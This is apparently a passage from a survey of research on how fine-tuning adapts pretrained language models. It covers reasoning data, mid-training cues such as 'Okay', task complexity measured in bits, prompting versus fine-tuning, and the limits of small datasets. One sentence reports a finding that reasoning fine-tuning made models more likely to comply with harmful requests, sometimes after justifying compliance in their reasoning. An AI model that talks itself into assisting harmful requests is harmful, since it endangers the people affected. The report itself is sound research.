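Countdown involves only simple arithmetic, yet training on examples of reasoning about it raised the best model's score by 27 points, while training on thousands of worked answers to real mathematics problems raised it by 2. The Countdown examples must have taught the model a way of working through problems, and the mathematics must have come from pretraining. InternLM2.5 is the largest of the three models but gained almost nothing from the same examples, presumably because it had learned less mathematics in pretraining.

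Fine-tuning on the same data also widened the differences in performance between the models. The two Qwen3 models were 3 points apart before fine-tuning and 18 points apart after it. On MATH-500, InternLM2.5 made twice as many errors as the larger Qwen3 model before fine-tuning and four times as many afterwards. The gap between their scores still shrank from 24 points to 15, but this was a ceiling effect.

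The number of examples mattered much less than the base model. Ren and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen3 model on 2,500 examples for the same number of steps, and it scored 61.7 on AIME and 94.9 on MATH-500. Eight times the data added 4 points on AIME and 0.2 on MATH-500.

### Base models that had already seen reasoning

A base model that can reason after so little fine-tuning may have learned to do so from ordinary web text. But many developers now finish pretraining with a stage called mid-training, on selected data that can include worked reasoning written by other models. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied where this ability comes from in Olmo-3-7B, whose developers published its training data.

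Before any training, researchers fixed the first two tokens of a model's answer, a full stop with two line breaks and then the word "Okay", and let the model continue. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 per cent. A copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 75 per cent, and that training had raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Longer answers do not explain the gain, because some other openings led to answers twice as long that scored worse than answers with no fixed opening.

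"Okay" works because it begins 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning examples in the model's mid-training set. To test this, Wang and colleagues returned to a checkpoint from before mid-training and repeated the stage on a smaller set of 10 billion tokens, with "okay" replaced by "chicken". Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37 per cent accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2 per cent for a model trained on the unedited set. Starting with "Okay" still gave 38 per cent, because the model had already learned to associate it with reasoning before mid-training. When they also put "Okay" before short questions in the data, the model responded to it by writing a question, and accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent.

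These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis in one sense, since two tokens had the effect of a long course of reinforcement learning. They also make the hypothesis less surprising, because a model trained on synthetic reasoning in mid-training has already had something very like reasoning fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B may be a similar case, since opening its answers with "Alright," raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent, and it also gained the most of any model from Ren and colleagues' examples.

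### Adaptation measured in bits

"Superficial" is a vague word, and a thousand examples can be a lot or a little depending on their length. One of LIMO's solutions can run to 16,000 tokens, whereas the label on one of the grower's leaves is a choice among five conditions and carries at most 2.3 bits. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis measurable by counting the information that adaptation adds. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score:

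*C*(*T*<sub>*δ*</sub> | *θ*) = min { length(*P*) : score<sub>*T*</sub>(*P*<sub>*θ*</sub>) ≥ *δ* }

Here *T* is the task, *δ* is the target score, *θ* is the model's weights, and *P*<sub>*θ*</sub> is a program that can use those weights without counting them toward its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but a short one with it. Like Whitney and colleagues' measures for probes, this one fixes the performance and quantifies what is needed to reach it.

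No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds:

- **Prompts.** The program holds a few compressed examples and places them in front of each question.
- **Training data.** The program holds a compressed set of examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
- **Weights.** The program holds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and adds them to the model.

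The model itself compresses the examples, much as a probe compresses labels in Voita and Titov's coding method. The description length excludes standard software libraries.

Without adaptation, no pretrained model in the study scored above 29.6 per cent on GSM8K. With a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, Olmo3 32B reached 72.2 per cent. Much of a program that short is the script that runs the model. A program of about 150 kilobytes, the size of one ImageNet photograph, reached 78.4 per cent, and much longer ones did little better.

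They then compared versions of the same model with random weights, after pretraining and after post-training. With random weights, Olmo3 7B scored at most 1.1 per cent on GSM8K, even with 395,000 training examples. After pretraining, its best score was 67.6 per cent, but reaching it took a program of about 600 kilobytes. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte brought hardly any further gain. Post-training also raised the highest score of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent. So pretraining made good scores possible, and post-training mostly shortened the programs needed to reach them.

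This account needs two caveats. The post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and for IFEval, the study's test of following instructions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the drop in complexity, because post-training had already done some of the adaptation that the programs would otherwise have had to do. Post-training also used far more data than a small fine-tuning set, with 37.5 billion tokens, or about 150 gigabytes, for SmolLM3.

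The upper limits can also be very loose. Pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model's weights. But those weights came from fine-tuning on a dataset that compresses to about 4 megabytes, so a much shorter program that contained the dataset and repeated the training should reach about the same score.

### Examples in the prompt or in the weights?

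Early comparisons suggested that in-context learning, which puts the examples in the prompt, generalised better than fine-tuning. However, they often compared prompting GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with fine-tuning models that have 350 million. In 2023, *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, by Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, compared the two methods on the same models with the same number of examples. It used seven OPT models from Meta, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and all pretrained on the same data, and repeated each test with ten different sets of 16 examples.

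In the main tasks, models judged whether one sentence implies another. Fine-tuning and in-context learning performed similarly on sentences like the training examples. The researchers also tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Models that only match words do poorly on it. The table gives fine-tuning's average lead over in-context learning on HANS, in points, after training on examples from RTE or MNLI.

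| Model size | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter model gave about the same result as prompting one with 30 billion. Results for both methods varied widely across different sets of 16 examples. The fine-tuning scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers used the full evaluation set, which has far more than 16 labels, to choose which saved copy of each model to report.

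Fine-tuning can use more examples than fit in a prompt. OPT's prompts hold 2,048 tokens, too few for 32 RTE examples, but adding fine-tuning examples, up to 128, kept raising the larger models' scores on HANS. The smallest models improved only on sentences like the training ones, so more examples again widened the gap between weak and strong pretrained models.

A newer comparison on the same models uses task complexity. For Olmo3 7B on GSM8K, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that prompts scored best among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a subset of the data scored best at medium lengths, and adapters trained on the full dataset scored best among the longest. The choice between a prompt and fine-tuning therefore depends partly on how much information about the task there is to give the model.

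### What a small set leaves out

A small set of examples cannot supply many facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data end, and wrote questions that required either the fact itself or a further step, such as naming the father of the singer with the most-streamed song of 2023. They found that a model already fine-tuned on multi-step questions learned and used the new events better than the base model did. So post-training can improve how a model takes in new knowledge, but the researchers still had to supply the events, either in the prompt or in training examples about each one.

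Longer thinking does not make up for missing facts either. Muennighoff and colleagues raised s1's AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 with budget forcing, which adds the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop thinking. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models with different amounts of thinking, using the same method on some of them, and concluded that extra thinking did not yet help on tasks that depend on knowledge.

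Skill at a task also keeps improving well after style stops changing. Raghavendra and colleagues found that Llama 3's formatting errors on GSM8K had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while its reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500. Large sets also still help on the hardest problems. Muennighoff and colleagues list a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning examples, which scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, well above s1. They leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever match it. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long reasoning examples can also make models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after justifying compliance in their reasoning.

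As the number of examples grew, the differences between pretrained models did not shrink as the thesis predicts. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples in mathematics, coding, multi-step questions and instruction following. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as

*P* ∝ *D*<sup>1/*b*</sup>

where *b* is a constant fitted to each curve. The models' curves never crossed, and the larger models often gained more from extra data than the smaller ones. The formula itself implies a widening gap. Suppose two models score 20 and 30 per cent after 100 examples and *b* is 5 for both (invented numbers). At 10,000 examples, both scores have grown by a factor of 2.5, to 50 and 75 per cent, and the gap has grown from 10 points to 25.

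Accuracy cannot pass 100 per cent, so the law must fail eventually, and the gap may then begin to close. In the EEG benchmark, too, the benefit of pretraining was still growing at the largest number of labels available. For a language model pretrained on trillions of tokens, 10,000 examples of school mathematics may still be early in the learning curve.
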